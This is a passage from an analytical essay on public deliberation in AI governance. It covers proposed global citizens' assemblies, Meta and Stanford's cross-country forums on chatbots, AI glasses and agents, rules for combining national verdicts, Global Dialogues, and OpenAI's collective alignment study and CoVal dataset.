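Some campaigners want a permanent body of this type. According to Democracy Without Borders, they were planning to launch a global citizens' assembly at the 2024 UN Summit of the Future. The organization also describes a proposal by political theorist Hélène Landemore and philosopher John Tasioulas to add an assembly of people from around the world to OpenAI's board, or to replace the board's appointed members with one. The Global Citizens' Assembly, successor to the 2021 assembly, now supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

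For several years, Landemore has argued for selecting citizens at random, for example in Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. The newest version of the argument, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. The assembly would consider how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. That question is harder than how a chatbot should behave, and no country overlay could settle it.

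Landemore and Tang base their argument on the stag hunt, a model from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith that the others will stay. Landemore and Tang think AI companies and the American and Chinese governments are in this position, because all would be better off with a shared slowdown but each fears that the others will race ahead.

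If so, the parties need assurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Outside evaluators could supply some of the verification, but they can't reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply.

The argument is weakest where it claims that everybody prefers the stag, meaning cooperation. A government that considers the dangers small, or the advantage of leading very large, would rather race even if it trusted its rivals completely, and an assembly's reassurance would not change that. This matters less for chatbot rules, since a company can adopt a default without waiting for its competitors. But the point about credible witnesses still applies, because users abroad have little reason to trust a transnational verdict if the company chose the members, the topic and the experts.

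In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out a plan that combines both designs. AI models would first consult very large numbers of people and then draft a short statement of what most of them want from AI and what they want it never to do. The organisers could break the results down by region to keep disagreements visible. People from many countries would then deliberate online and revise the draft. Landemore regards Meta's 2022 forum as a preview of this step. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed their conclusions into a global assembly with the power to ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

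The local assemblies would show what each country thinks, and the global assembly would have to reconcile their conclusions. In Meta's forums, company staff do this. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a simpler arrangement in which partner organisations hold local dialogues using a common framework and a global report combines the findings. Unlike the members of a global assembly, the people who write that report are neither elected nor chosen by lot.

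Landemore acknowledges two weaknesses in the first stage. Companies can most easily reach their own users, who do not represent the world, and the models that summarise the users' answers may distort them. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, in which the values in some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society surveyed. On representation, she replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. This is true, but the correction often took more than a century, and the original constitutions shaped the debate in the meantime.

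### Languages, cost and who convenes

A transnational panel of any size needs interpreters. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022 had four panels of 200 randomly selected people from all 27 member states, with interpretation between 24 official languages. Interpreting directly from each language into every other would take 24 × 23 = 552 combinations. Interpreters can cut this to 46 by going through one common language, but most remarks then pass through two interpreters before reaching a listener. The Global Assembly used English as its working language, and local organisations helped members who did not speak it.

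Interpretation also reduces speaking time. In an hour, each member of a group of ten can speak for six minutes, or three if an interpreter repeats every remark after the speaker finishes.

Grouping members by language avoids most of this. Spaniards can talk with Mexicans and Colombians at no extra cost. A group of Indians, Nigerians and Americans could meet in English, but Indians who are comfortable debating in English are richer and better educated than most Indians. Japanese speakers would mostly meet other people from Japan, so for them a transnational panel would be almost the same as a national one.

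Parallel panels don't need interpreters during the discussion, but they still depend on translated questions. Meta's 2023 forum included a question about "edgy" replies, and "edgy" has no obvious equivalent in German or Portuguese. If one translator chooses a word closer to "witty" and another chooses one closer to "offensive", the countries will seem to disagree by several points even when their views are the same.

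Giving each country its own panel costs more with every country added. Panels of 200 in about 190 countries would take 38,000 participants, nearly six times as many as in the 2022 forum. At the 2023 rate of participation, polling firms would have to interview about 400,000 people to find them. A single transnational panel for the whole world could have a few hundred members, and most of the extra expense would be for recruiting in places without polling firms, providing internet connections to members who lack them, and hiring interpreters.

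Landemore asks companies to start the process because they have the money and can reach a billion people, but she would have the United Nations convene the final assembly so that companies do not end up owning the process. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states taking part, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Citizens' Track on AI has since published recommendations for including citizens in the next Dialogue.

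However, the UN is an organisation of governments, and Landemore and Tang want an assembly that is independent of governments. Some member states punish people for what they say about religion or politics, and citizens of those states might speak carefully in an assembly that their own government had helped set up. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that civil society should build the alternative to company rule because only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful. Independent funding is harder to find, because a non-profit that pays for thousands of hours of interpretation will probably need money from a government, a company or a rich donor.

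### Combining four results into one

With parallel panels the difficulty comes at the end, when a company has several percentages and one global default to set. One proposal in the 2023 forum was to let users interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds". Chang and colleagues report these results:

| Country | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 63.7% | 22.7% |
| Germany | 47.3% | 32.4% |
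| Spain | 47.5% | 30.8% |
| United States | 41.8% | 37.4% |

The remaining participants in each country took neither side. Whether the four countries together approved of the proposal depends on the aggregation rule, which turns their results into one verdict.

| Aggregation rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average the four countries | 50.1% in favour | Approved |
| Count all participants equally | 49.5% in favour | Rejected |
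| Weight countries by population | 49.7% in favour | Rejected |
| Require a majority in most countries | 1 country of 4 | Rejected |
| Require more supporters than opponents in every country | 4 countries of 4 | Approved |

The third row is based on populations of roughly 340 million for the United States, 212 million for Brazil, 84 million for Germany and 48 million for Spain. A company that wanted permissive chatbots could accurately cite the first or last row of results, and a company that wanted restrictive ones could just as accurately cite any of the others.

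The choice of countries has a larger effect than the choice between the first three rules. The average falls to 45.5% without Brazil and rises to 52.8% without the United States. Meta chose the countries before the forum, so it could not have known these numbers, but the narrow majority in the first row still depends on which countries it happened to choose.

Sampling error makes the narrow results narrower still. For a simple random sample of *n* people with a share *p* in favour, the usual 95% margin is

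$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for each country and about 2.5 points for the average of the four. True support could be anywhere from 47.6% to 52.5%, and the difference between 50.1% and 49.5% is too small to be meaningful. Germany and Spain might have small majorities in favour. In the United States, supporters lead opponents by 4.4 points, but the margin of error on that lead is almost nine, so even the result in the last row of the table is secure in only three countries. These margins are too narrow, because weighting usually increases the error and the formula assumes a random sample, but the respondents came from a pool of volunteers.

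Adding up these answers is also a problem because the meaning of "within legal bounds" depends on the country. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but constitutionally protected in the United States, so a German who approved of the proposal was approving of less than an American who did. If the company made the proposal its global default, it would have to decide which country's law sets the bounds, and no participant had been asked about that.

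### Which rule can be defended

Counting all participants equally is hard to justify. Spain has more influence than Brazil under this rule only because 414 Spaniards and 336 Brazilians took part. If 100 of the Spaniards had missed the panel because of the weather, the verdict would have shifted for no good reason.

Averaging results across countries gives each country equal weight, as the UN General Assembly does. That can make sense when countries are the parties to an agreement. But it also gives each Spaniard about seven times the influence of each American, which someone who believes that everyone affected by a global default should have an equal say can't accept. On that view, countries should be weighted by the number of people affected. Population is a rough substitute for that number. The number of users would be closer for some questions, but it would leave out people harmed by chatbots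 they don't use, and it would give the most influence to the countries where the company has already sold the most.

If countries are weighted by population, a large country can outvote all the others. A rule could instead require support from both a share of the people and a share of the countries. The Council of the European Union does this for most of its laws, which need the support of 55% of member states with 65% of the population. Or the weights could rise more slowly than population. The European Parliament gives small countries more seats per head than large ones, and the Conference on the Future of Europe distributed places on its panels on the same principle.

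The researchers behind Anthropic's American exercise had a similar worry about large groups, so they multiplied the groups' rates of agreement. Applied to countries, their method favours even support over lopsided support. The proposal about legal bounds scores 0.060. Personalisation from online activity scores 0.053, because its average support is almost the same (49.8%) but Brazil and Germany are much further apart on it. Multiplication can rank proposals, but it doesn't determine what score is high enough.

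An average of 31% opposed letting users interact as they like, so a proposal to forbid this would probably have failed by a wider margin than the proposal to allow it. If both need 50%, neither passes and the company does what it already planned. Requiring a majority to restrict a product is therefore a different system from requiring a majority to permit a feature, even if companies describe both as majority rule.

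Population weights seem the most defensible for a global default that users can change, because a user who loses the vote can still opt out. Where users can't opt out, the case for also requiring support in every country, or nearly every country, is stronger, because being outvoted matters more. For country overlays, the company shouldn't combine countries' results at all. The company should publish its rule before the results arrive, because five rules and four countries offer enough combinations to justify almost any verdict afterwards.

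### What India would change

India has taken part in three of Meta's four most recent forums, but it was not among the four countries in 2023. If India were added to those four, its population of about 1.45 billion would be more than two-thirds of the combined total.

Suppose 60% of Indian participants had favoured the proposal. The average of the five countries would be 52.1%, and the population-weighted result would be 56.7%. If only 40% had favoured it, the figures would be 48.1% and 43.1%. In either case, the population-weighted verdict matches India's. Even if 70% in each of the other four countries were in favour, 40% support in India would bring the population-weighted result just below half.

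If there are twice as many Indians as people in the other four countries combined, perhaps Indians should usually prevail on a shared default. But weighting by population would make the verdict depend on a very small number of people. The 2025 wearables forum had 250 Indian participants, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. A sample of that size would give the Indian figure a margin of error of about six points, which would add about four points of uncertainty to the combined result. Each participant would represent almost six million Indians. A company that intends to weight by population should also recruit by population, or at least make the Indian panel several times larger than the Spanish one.

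It would also have to treat India as more than one public. The Indian constitution lists 22 languages, and a panel that worked only in Hindi and English would exclude many people in the south and east. If regional differences within India are as large as the differences between Spain and Germany, a single Indian percentage hides as much disagreement as the European average does.

One compromise is to weight each country by the square root of its population, which gives India 44% of the total instead of 68%. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed weights like these in 1946 for assemblies in which each country casts all its votes as a block. In such an assembly, weights proportional to population give people in large countries too much power. That argument doesn't apply to an average of percentages, because Indians who disagree with their country's majority still count towards the total,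 so square-root weights would only make each Indian count for less.

### Forums that a company pays for

Meta commissions its forums and helps write the briefing materials. In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine the purpose, deliberation and results of exercises that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

Meta says the metaverse forum played a direct role in its decision to offer people who build worlds on its Horizon platform "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual spaces. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta would have added the tool anyway. The change was also modest and cost the company little, so it doesn't show what would happen if a panel demanded something expensive.

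Alnemr argues in *Emancipation cannot be programmed* that experts design deliberative exercises from above, so the exercises may achieve good deliberation without being democratic. She is especially critical of replacing human facilitators with algorithms, as Meta's forums do. In 2023 Stanford's online platform managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet members, stepped in when people were rude and moved each group through an agenda of 38 proposals. An automated moderator treats an American and a German group alike, which helps comparison. But what counts as rude and what silence means differ between countries, so identical treatment may suit one group better than the other.

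The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and favors studying publics that endure. A group that disbands after a weekend can't check a year later whether the company that consulted it has ignored it. Landemore is much more sympathetic to the method, but she similarly criticizes Meta's forums on AI as one-off pilots that measured sentiment. She wants Meta to turn them into a standing global institution.

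The organisers have responded to some of this. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* promises to disclose more about how Meta uses the results, hold calls with past participants about what happened, and have an international group of independent researchers evaluate the data. Disclosure would help most, if Meta also lists the recommendations it rejected. The researchers are a real check on the analysis, but Meta supports their work and they can only study the questions the forums asked.

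Meta's funding probably affects the counting of responses less than other parts of the forum. Stanford runs the surveys and publishes the results country by country, including those that are awkward for Meta, such as German opposition to using people's online activity. The greater risk is Meta's influence over which countries take part, which proposals they consider and how the results are used. An outside body could choose the countries by lot and let participants add proposals without making the forum much more expensive. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's forums and Anthropic's American exercise as promising first steps towards democratic processes that improve public involvement and trust.

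In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes giving boards of randomly selected citizens the authority to govern the algorithms of large platforms, so that neither companies nor governments hold too much power over them. The company could then no longer pick the results it likes. The choice of countries would also matter far more, because a board of Americans with authority over a global chatbot could impose rules on Indonesians that an advisory forum could only suggest.

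## Where national verdicts agree and where they differ

The risk in applying one country's verdict in another depends on how often informed people in the two countries disagree. Meta's forum of October 2023 is the best source of evidence on this, because its four national panels rated the same proposals. This table shows how much support some of those proposals had after the discussions, using the results that Chang and colleagues published.

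| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 83.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 30.2% | 24.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73.3% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.1% |
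| Let joke-telling characters risk giving offence | 45.7% | 44.8% | 49.2% | 52.7% |
| Design chatbots to be human-like | 48.2% | 39.6% | 53.7% | 43.4% |

The panels agreed most about disclosure. In every country, fewer than four in ten participants wanted a chatbot to use past conversations without the user's knowledge, but large majorities accepted it if the user knew. Disclosure also changed opinion on other subjects. Across the four countries, 14.8% to 23.6% wanted chatbots to be as human-like as possible even if users didn't know about it, compared with 51.7% to 63.4% if they did. Majorities in all four countries opposed letting people secretly use a chatbot to help with their relationships, but majorities accepted it if the other person knew.

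The four panels agreed on openness, but not fully on how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a machine. None of the forum's four options won a majority in any country. The most popular in every country was a single notice at registration, with support ranging from 39% in the United States to 49% in Germany. But 56% of the Americans wanted further reminders, either with every reply or every few questions, compared with just under half in each of the other countries. A company that compares only the most popular options would therefore miss that the United States was the one country where a majority wanted more than a single notice.

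After deliberating, Spain was the only one of the four countries with a majority in favour of human-like design. Before the weekend, Spanish support had been the lowest of the four at 37.7%, but it rose by 16 points while German support fell slightly. An ordinary poll taken before the weekend would therefore not have predicted the Spanish verdict.

Some national differences may depend on wording. Two proposals would have let users do mostly as they liked with a chatbot. One specified that users were informed and mentioned romantic relationships, and its support ranged only from 36.6% to 37.7%. The other, the proposal about legal bounds, applied whether or not users were informed and didn't mention romance. It won a majority only in Brazil. Brazilians probably weren't thinking of romance when they approved it, since 78.2% of them also wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship.

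The countries also can't be ranked consistently from cautious to permissive. Germans were the most opposed to personalisation from online activity, yet they were the keenest on chatbots that respond to a user's emotional cues, provided the user knows (76.3%, compared with 61.3% of Americans). German support was 20 points lower for chatbots that draw out the user's deepest thoughts and feelings, and Brazilians were the keenest on those, at 71.2%. So a company can't safely predict how Germans will view a new feature from a general belief that they worry about privacy.

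Differences within a country can be larger than differences between countries. Before the discussions, around 60% of German men but around 35% of German women favoured the proposals that would let chatbots risk giving offence, and the weekend did little to change this. After the discussions, the four national figures for joke-telling characters were within eight points of one another. On that question, a company could have predicted someone's view better from their gender than from whether they were German or Brazilian.

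### Whether discussion brings countries closer

People in different countries might disagree only because they start with different information. If so, a common briefing and a weekend of discussion should bring their views closer together. A simple test is whether the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest support for a proposal shrinks after the briefing and discussion.

Chang and colleagues give percentages to one decimal place for 33 questions on which participants rated a proposal or placed themselves on a scale. The gap narrowed on 21 of these questions and widened on 12, and the average gap fell from 13.9 percentage points to 12.0. The gap narrowed by at least five points on eight questions and widened by that much on only two.

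| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Use online activity to personalise replies | 37.0 | 32.9 |
| Let people secretly use chatbots in their relationships | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Let joke-telling characters risk giving offence | 14.9 | 7.9 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Let users do as they like within legal bounds | 19.0 | 21.9 |
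| Design chatbots to be human-like | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| Draw out the user's deepest thoughts, if the user knows | 8.1 | 15.0 |
| Keep entertainment chatbots to their role | 1.9 | 10.4 |

Whether the gap narrowed or widened seems to depend on the subject. It narrowed on five of the six questions about personal data but widened on four of the five about human-likeness and emotion. Perhaps arguments about data are similar everywhere, while people's feelings about a machine that imitates a person depend more on where they live. Five or six questions on each subject are too few to be confident of this.

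The gap between countries can widen even when they all move in the same direction. Support for keeping entertainment chatbots to their role rose in all four countries, by 6 points in Brazil and nearly 16 in the United States. The discussions seem to have increased support in every country, but more in some than in others.

Some of the narrowing between countries came from people making up their minds. German support for letting informed users do as they like, including romance, rose by 11.5 points, which almost closed the gap with the other countries. German opposition hardly changed, from 50.2% to 50.5%, while the share of Germans who had no opinion or were in the middle fell by about as much as support rose. Germans and Americans may therefore have been closer at the start than the first survey suggested.

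Even if the four publics thought exactly alike, chance would produce an average gap of about five points between the highest and lowest results in samples of this size. The final gap of 1.1 points on romance is therefore partly luck. The average final gap of 12.0 points is more than twice what chance would produce, so real differences between the countries remained after the discussions.

The four panels also probably did not end the weekend equally well informed. Afterwards, 60.0% of Germans but only 32.7% of Brazilians could identify what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (to present something false as fact). The Brazilians had started lower and gained less. If they had learned as much as the Germans about how chatbots go wrong, they might have become warier of them. The forum can't show whether they would have, but the gap in knowledge is a reason not to treat all of the remaining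 disagreement as a difference in values.

Discussion brought the four countries a little closer on most questions, but another similar weekend would probably not close the largest gaps.

### Using one country's verdict to predict another's

A foreign verdict can be evidence even where it has no authority, and the 2023 results let us check how good that evidence would have been. If a company had held only the American panel and used it to predict the results of the other three, a prediction would have been right when more than half of participants supported the proposal in both countries or in neither.

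Most of the proposals were popular, so some predictions are easy. A company that ignored the American results and assumed every proposal would win a majority would also have been right more often than not. The table compares the two methods on the same 33 questions, and the last column gives the average difference between American support and support in each country.

| Country | Right, using the American result | Right, assuming everything passes | Average difference in support |
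|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 30 | 19 | 6.5 points |
| Brazil | 28 | 21 | 6.8 points |
| Spain | 28 | 23 | 5.7 points |

The American panel was a good guide to all three countries and clearly better than assuming approval. The differences in how well it matched each country mean little. Spanish support was the closest to American support on average, but Spain tied for the fewest matches because several of its results fell just across the 50% line from the American ones. Brazil and Germany matched each other best, agreeing on 31 of the 33 questions despite being the furthest apart on online activity.

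The American panel's verdicts wrongly predicted those of other countries only on questions that closely divided Americans. On 20 questions, American support was either above 60% or below 40%, and the other three countries took the same side as the Americans every time. On the other 13 questions, American support was between 40% and 60%, and 13 of the 39 predictions (one per country for each question) were wrong. This suggests that a company could rely on a lopsided verdict abroad but should hold a local panel when the verdict is close.

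That rule fits these results so well partly because it was based on them. It also treats very different levels of support as agreement. For example, personalisation with the user's permission counts as agreement between Germany and Brazil, although support was far higher in Brazil. The four countries are also fairly alike. All are democracies with largely Christian histories, and their participants deliberated in European languages, so a harder test of the rule would need a country that differs more from these four.

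### Indians and Americans on AI glasses

In November 2025, Meta and Stanford held separate panels in the United States and India on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can film and interpret what the wearer sees. One of the forum's guiding questions was who should decide the rules or norms for this technology (Meta, *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*). The full American results cover 319 participants (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) and the Indian results cover 261 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026), slightly more than the round numbers in the first announcement.

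Participants rated five answers to the question of who should decide how people use the glasses in public. They could support as many as they liked.

| Who should decide in public settings | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves, following social norms | 59.2% | 67.9% | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| Governments | 31.6% | 38.9% | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Companies | 22.7% | 23.9% | 57.6% | 53.3% |
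| The AI assistant on the glasses | 21.5% | 19.6% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Nobody (there should be no rules) | 35.8% | 24.3% | 42.2% | 37.0% |

The clearest difference is over whether governments should decide. Three-quarters of the Indians wanted them to, compared with under two-fifths of the Americans, and support rose slightly more in India during the discussions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that Americans distrusted the government's motives and competence and doubted that it could enforce the rules. One Indian participant said the government had the "strongest authority".

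Nearly as many Indians wanted people to decide for themselves as wanted governments to decide, so at least 45% must have supported both. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the Indian preference for governments as slight. Unlike most Americans, Indians accept a government role alongside personal choice.

The Indian participants were also more favourable than the Americans to all five answers, with average support of 57% against 35%. People in some countries agree more readily with whatever statement a survey presents, so part of the 35-point gap over governments may reflect that habit rather than views about governments. If the habit accounted for the whole 22-point difference in averages, about 13 points of the gap would remain. But Indians may be more willing to accept several authorities at once, in which case the 35-point figure is the right one. Asking participants to rank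 the five answers would have helped to separate these explanations.

The panels agreed on other questions. About 80% in each country wanted workplaces and schools to set the rules on their own premises, after American support rose by nearly 18 points. In private settings, 83.5% of Americans and 79.2% of Indians wanted users to decide. Large majorities in both countries also wanted the glasses to record only when the wearer tells them to.

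Indians and Americans disagreed about glasses that choose what to record but ask permission first, which 76.1% of Indians and 46.0% of Americans supported. Support for glasses that decide on their own when to record was lower, at 39.4% in India and 16.0% in the United States. (The text of the Indian report gives 29.4% in one place, but the figures in its table add up only with 39.4%.) People in both countries worried about bystanders who might not want to be filmed. A personal setting on the wearer's glasses can't resolve this disagreement because it doesn't protect bystanders.

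The American panel predicted the Indian panel much less well than it had predicted the 2023 panels. American and Indian majorities matched on 18 of 27 questions about recording and who should decide, while assuming that Indians would approve everything would have been right on 15. The rule about lopsided verdicts also fails here. On six questions, all about whether companies or governments should decide, American support was below 40% but most Indians were in favour. American support for company rules was only 23.9%, and a company that took this clear rejection as a safe guide to other countries would have been wrong about India.

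The wearables forum can't be compared exactly with the 2023 forum, because its participants answered different questions, and several of the 27 repeat the same question for another setting. Discussion still had much the same effect. The gap between Indians and Americans narrowed on 21 questions, widened on five and stayed the same on one, and the average gap fell from 23.9 points to 20.1. Some of this again came from undecided people making up their minds. About a tenth of Americans typically had no view at the start, compared with about 3% of Indians, so American support had more room to rise.

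Differences between the participants may also explain some of the difference in verdicts. The Indian participants deliberated in Hindi and were 32 years old on average, while the Americans were 48. Almost 45% of the Indian participants were graduates, and only 17.6% came from rural areas, where most Indians live. Also, 84.8% of the Indian participants thought AI glasses would help them do what they need to do at work, compared with 35.8% of the Americans. People who expect a product to be useful might accept it on looser terms, whatever they think of governments.

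The panels also differed in how they experienced the discussion. Among Indian participants, 50.9% agreed that the online platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, compared with 20% of Americans. This could reflect the same readiness to agree with statements. If it doesn't, the platform worked noticeably differently in the two countries, although it was supposed to work the same way in both.

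### Agents, and how quickly a verdict ages

The other forum of November 2025, on AI agents that carry out tasks for their users, produced more agreement between Indians and Americans. According to Meta, participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that they became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. These views are close to what Brazilians, Germans, Spaniards and Americans had concluded about chatbots two years earlier. Together, the two forums are respectable evidence that informed people in quite different countries want to know what an AI system is doing and to be able to stop it.

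More specific verdicts may not last as well. After the 2023 discussions, 54.4% of the American participants thought AI had a positive effect on their lives. In 2025 the figure was 38.2% before the discussions and 47.2% after. In India, the results were almost identical in 2024 and 2025, at 83.1% and 82.3%. Each panel had different participants, so the American decline may partly reflect who volunteered. Still, an American verdict from 2023 on human-like chatbots may now be a poor guide to what informed Americans think, let alone people abroad.

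### Global Dialogues: many countries, short sessions

The forums on AI have covered nine countries. Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations run by the Collective Intelligence Project, covers about 70. It recruits people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research, and questions them on Remesh, a platform where they type answers to open questions and vote on answers that others have written. The organisers fill quotas for different groups, translate between languages, and look for both the answers that most people like and those that appeal across groups.

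It isn't clear how many people have taken part. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, while its 2025 review, *Democracy and AI*, reports six rounds and more than 10,000 participants. An earlier pilot might explain the extra round, but not why the longer series has fewer people. The lower figure may count individuals, and the higher one may count people once for each round they joined. The project should clarify what each figure counts, because they imply about 860 and 1,670 participants per round, respectively.

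With either figure, a round has too few people to measure national opinion. An even spread over 70 countries would give between 12 and 24 people per country. Even with 24, the margin of error is about 20 points, so a result of 60% support could mean that actual support is anywhere from 40% to 80%. Figures for whole regions are more usable because they include more people.

In its review, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that people across cultures worried about fairness and misinformation. They wanted AI systems to be transparent, to explain decisions and to give people a way to challenge them, and they broadly supported restrictions on personal agents and automated decisions. The project also reports that preferences diverge by region, culture and lived experience, but it doesn't name any question on which they do, so the review is much less useful for deciding where a country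 needs its own rule. The project's data is public, so other researchers can look for the regional differences.

The worldwide figures are still informative about some of the 2023 forum's subjects. In the Collective Intelligence Project's index, 54% find AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but only 17% find AI romantic partners acceptable. The 2023 panels similarly accepted friendly companionship and rejected romance. The exact wording matters before relying on other results. The index reports that 58% trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, while the review reports that 58% think AI could make better decisions for them than local representatives, and someone could easily believe one of these without the other.

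The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. In that time people can read what others wrote and perhaps reconsider, but they can hardly deliberate as members of a deliberative poll do over a weekend. The project calls the exercise deliberation, and its review says that participants give considered judgments after exposure to trade-offs and disagreement, but Global Dialogues is better understood as an open-ended survey in which people see some of each other's answers. It can reveal concerns that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, including in dozens of countries where no panel has met. It doesn't show what people there would think after a proper discussion, which could be different, as the Spanish reversal on human-like chatbots suggests.

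The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced a round of Global Dialogues on AI agents and a partnership in Stanford's industry-wide forum. If Indians and Americans answered some of the same questions in both, the difference between the two sets of answers would indicate how much a weekend of deliberation adds compared with an hour on a website.

### OpenAI's thousand raters

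For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each person read between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values might differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible chatbot replies and explained their choice. They worked alone, so this too falls short of deliberation.

To check whether people's choices fitted its Model Spec, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to that document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

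That 80% is less reassuring than it sounds because, as OpenAI points out, the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data and may have favoured replies people like regardless of the Model Spec. Participants could also choose only among replies that OpenAI had generated, to prompts it had written. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest, but it didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant.

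An average over 19 countries is also a poor guide to any one of them. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. Participants had to be able to read English, although they could write their explanations in their own language. This requirement excludes most people in Japan or Mexico, and those who qualify have probably had more contact with American culture than others in their country. The sample may therefore make countries look more alike than they are.

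In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset from the same study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants also rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The criteria record some of the reasons behind people's choices, which the percentages from a deliberative poll do not.

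One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage between a man and several wives, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted it to leave out religious and moral commentary unless the user asked. The full version of the dataset includes both requests. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. For this prompt, those criteria are that the reply should be neutral and factual, mention gender equality and use simple analogies, so the request for Islamic context is left out. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

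In another example, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The shorter version requires the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people hold this moral position, but countries differ sharply on it, and a sample of English readers, one-third of them American, was more likely than most to adopt it. A company that trained a model on this criterion would apply the sample's view to families everywhere. It might be right to do so, but a majority among these participants isn't evidence that families elsewhere share the view.

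Each prompt had about 17 participants on average. If participants from each country were spread evenly across the prompts, five or six of the 17 would have been American, with fewer than one from each of the other countries. The data therefore can't show how Kenyans and Japanese differ over the question about Senegal. Researchers could get around this by pooling many prompts on similar themes, but they would lose the detail that makes the dataset valuable.

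The scoring method can also give one person a great deal of influence. In the full version, a reply's score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\bar r_i\, n_i^{1/4}$$

The sum covers the criteria that the reply meets, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of a criterion, $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, and *M* is the highest total a reply could reach. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 10 to the sum, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Nobody else could rate a criterion that a participant added. If that participant rated it 10, it also contributes 10, so one person's strong opinion can count as much as the moderate agreement of 16 people.

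Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study, on 140 of the prompts, to test whether the scores predict what people prefer. In it, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked newly written replies. When two replies had different scores, people chose the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, and the new participants did so about as often as those who had written the criteria. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores put about 75% of the pairs in the same order as the average. The average is easier to predict than individual choices because people's disagreements partly cancel out.

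The newcomers' result is some evidence that one group's criteria are useful for another group with a wider geographical spread. But 60% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the study had fewer than ten newcomers per country on average, too few to tell whether the criteria work equally well in each country.

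## The case for one rule everywhere

On many questions, informed people in different countries want much the same from a chatbot, so a single rule does little harm. It does more harm on questions like personalisation from online activity, which most Brazilians wanted and half of the Germans opposed. Using one rule for such questions overrules at least one informed public, so it needs a justification.

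### Equal treatment

Suppose a student in Lagos and a student in Hamburg ask the same chatbot whether to leave university and start a business. One argument for a single rule has two premises. The first is that a company that treats two users differently owes them a reason that has to do with their situations. The second is that being in different countries isn't such a reason, because it doesn't by itself change what either student needs. If both premises hold, the students should get the same answer unless something else about them differs.

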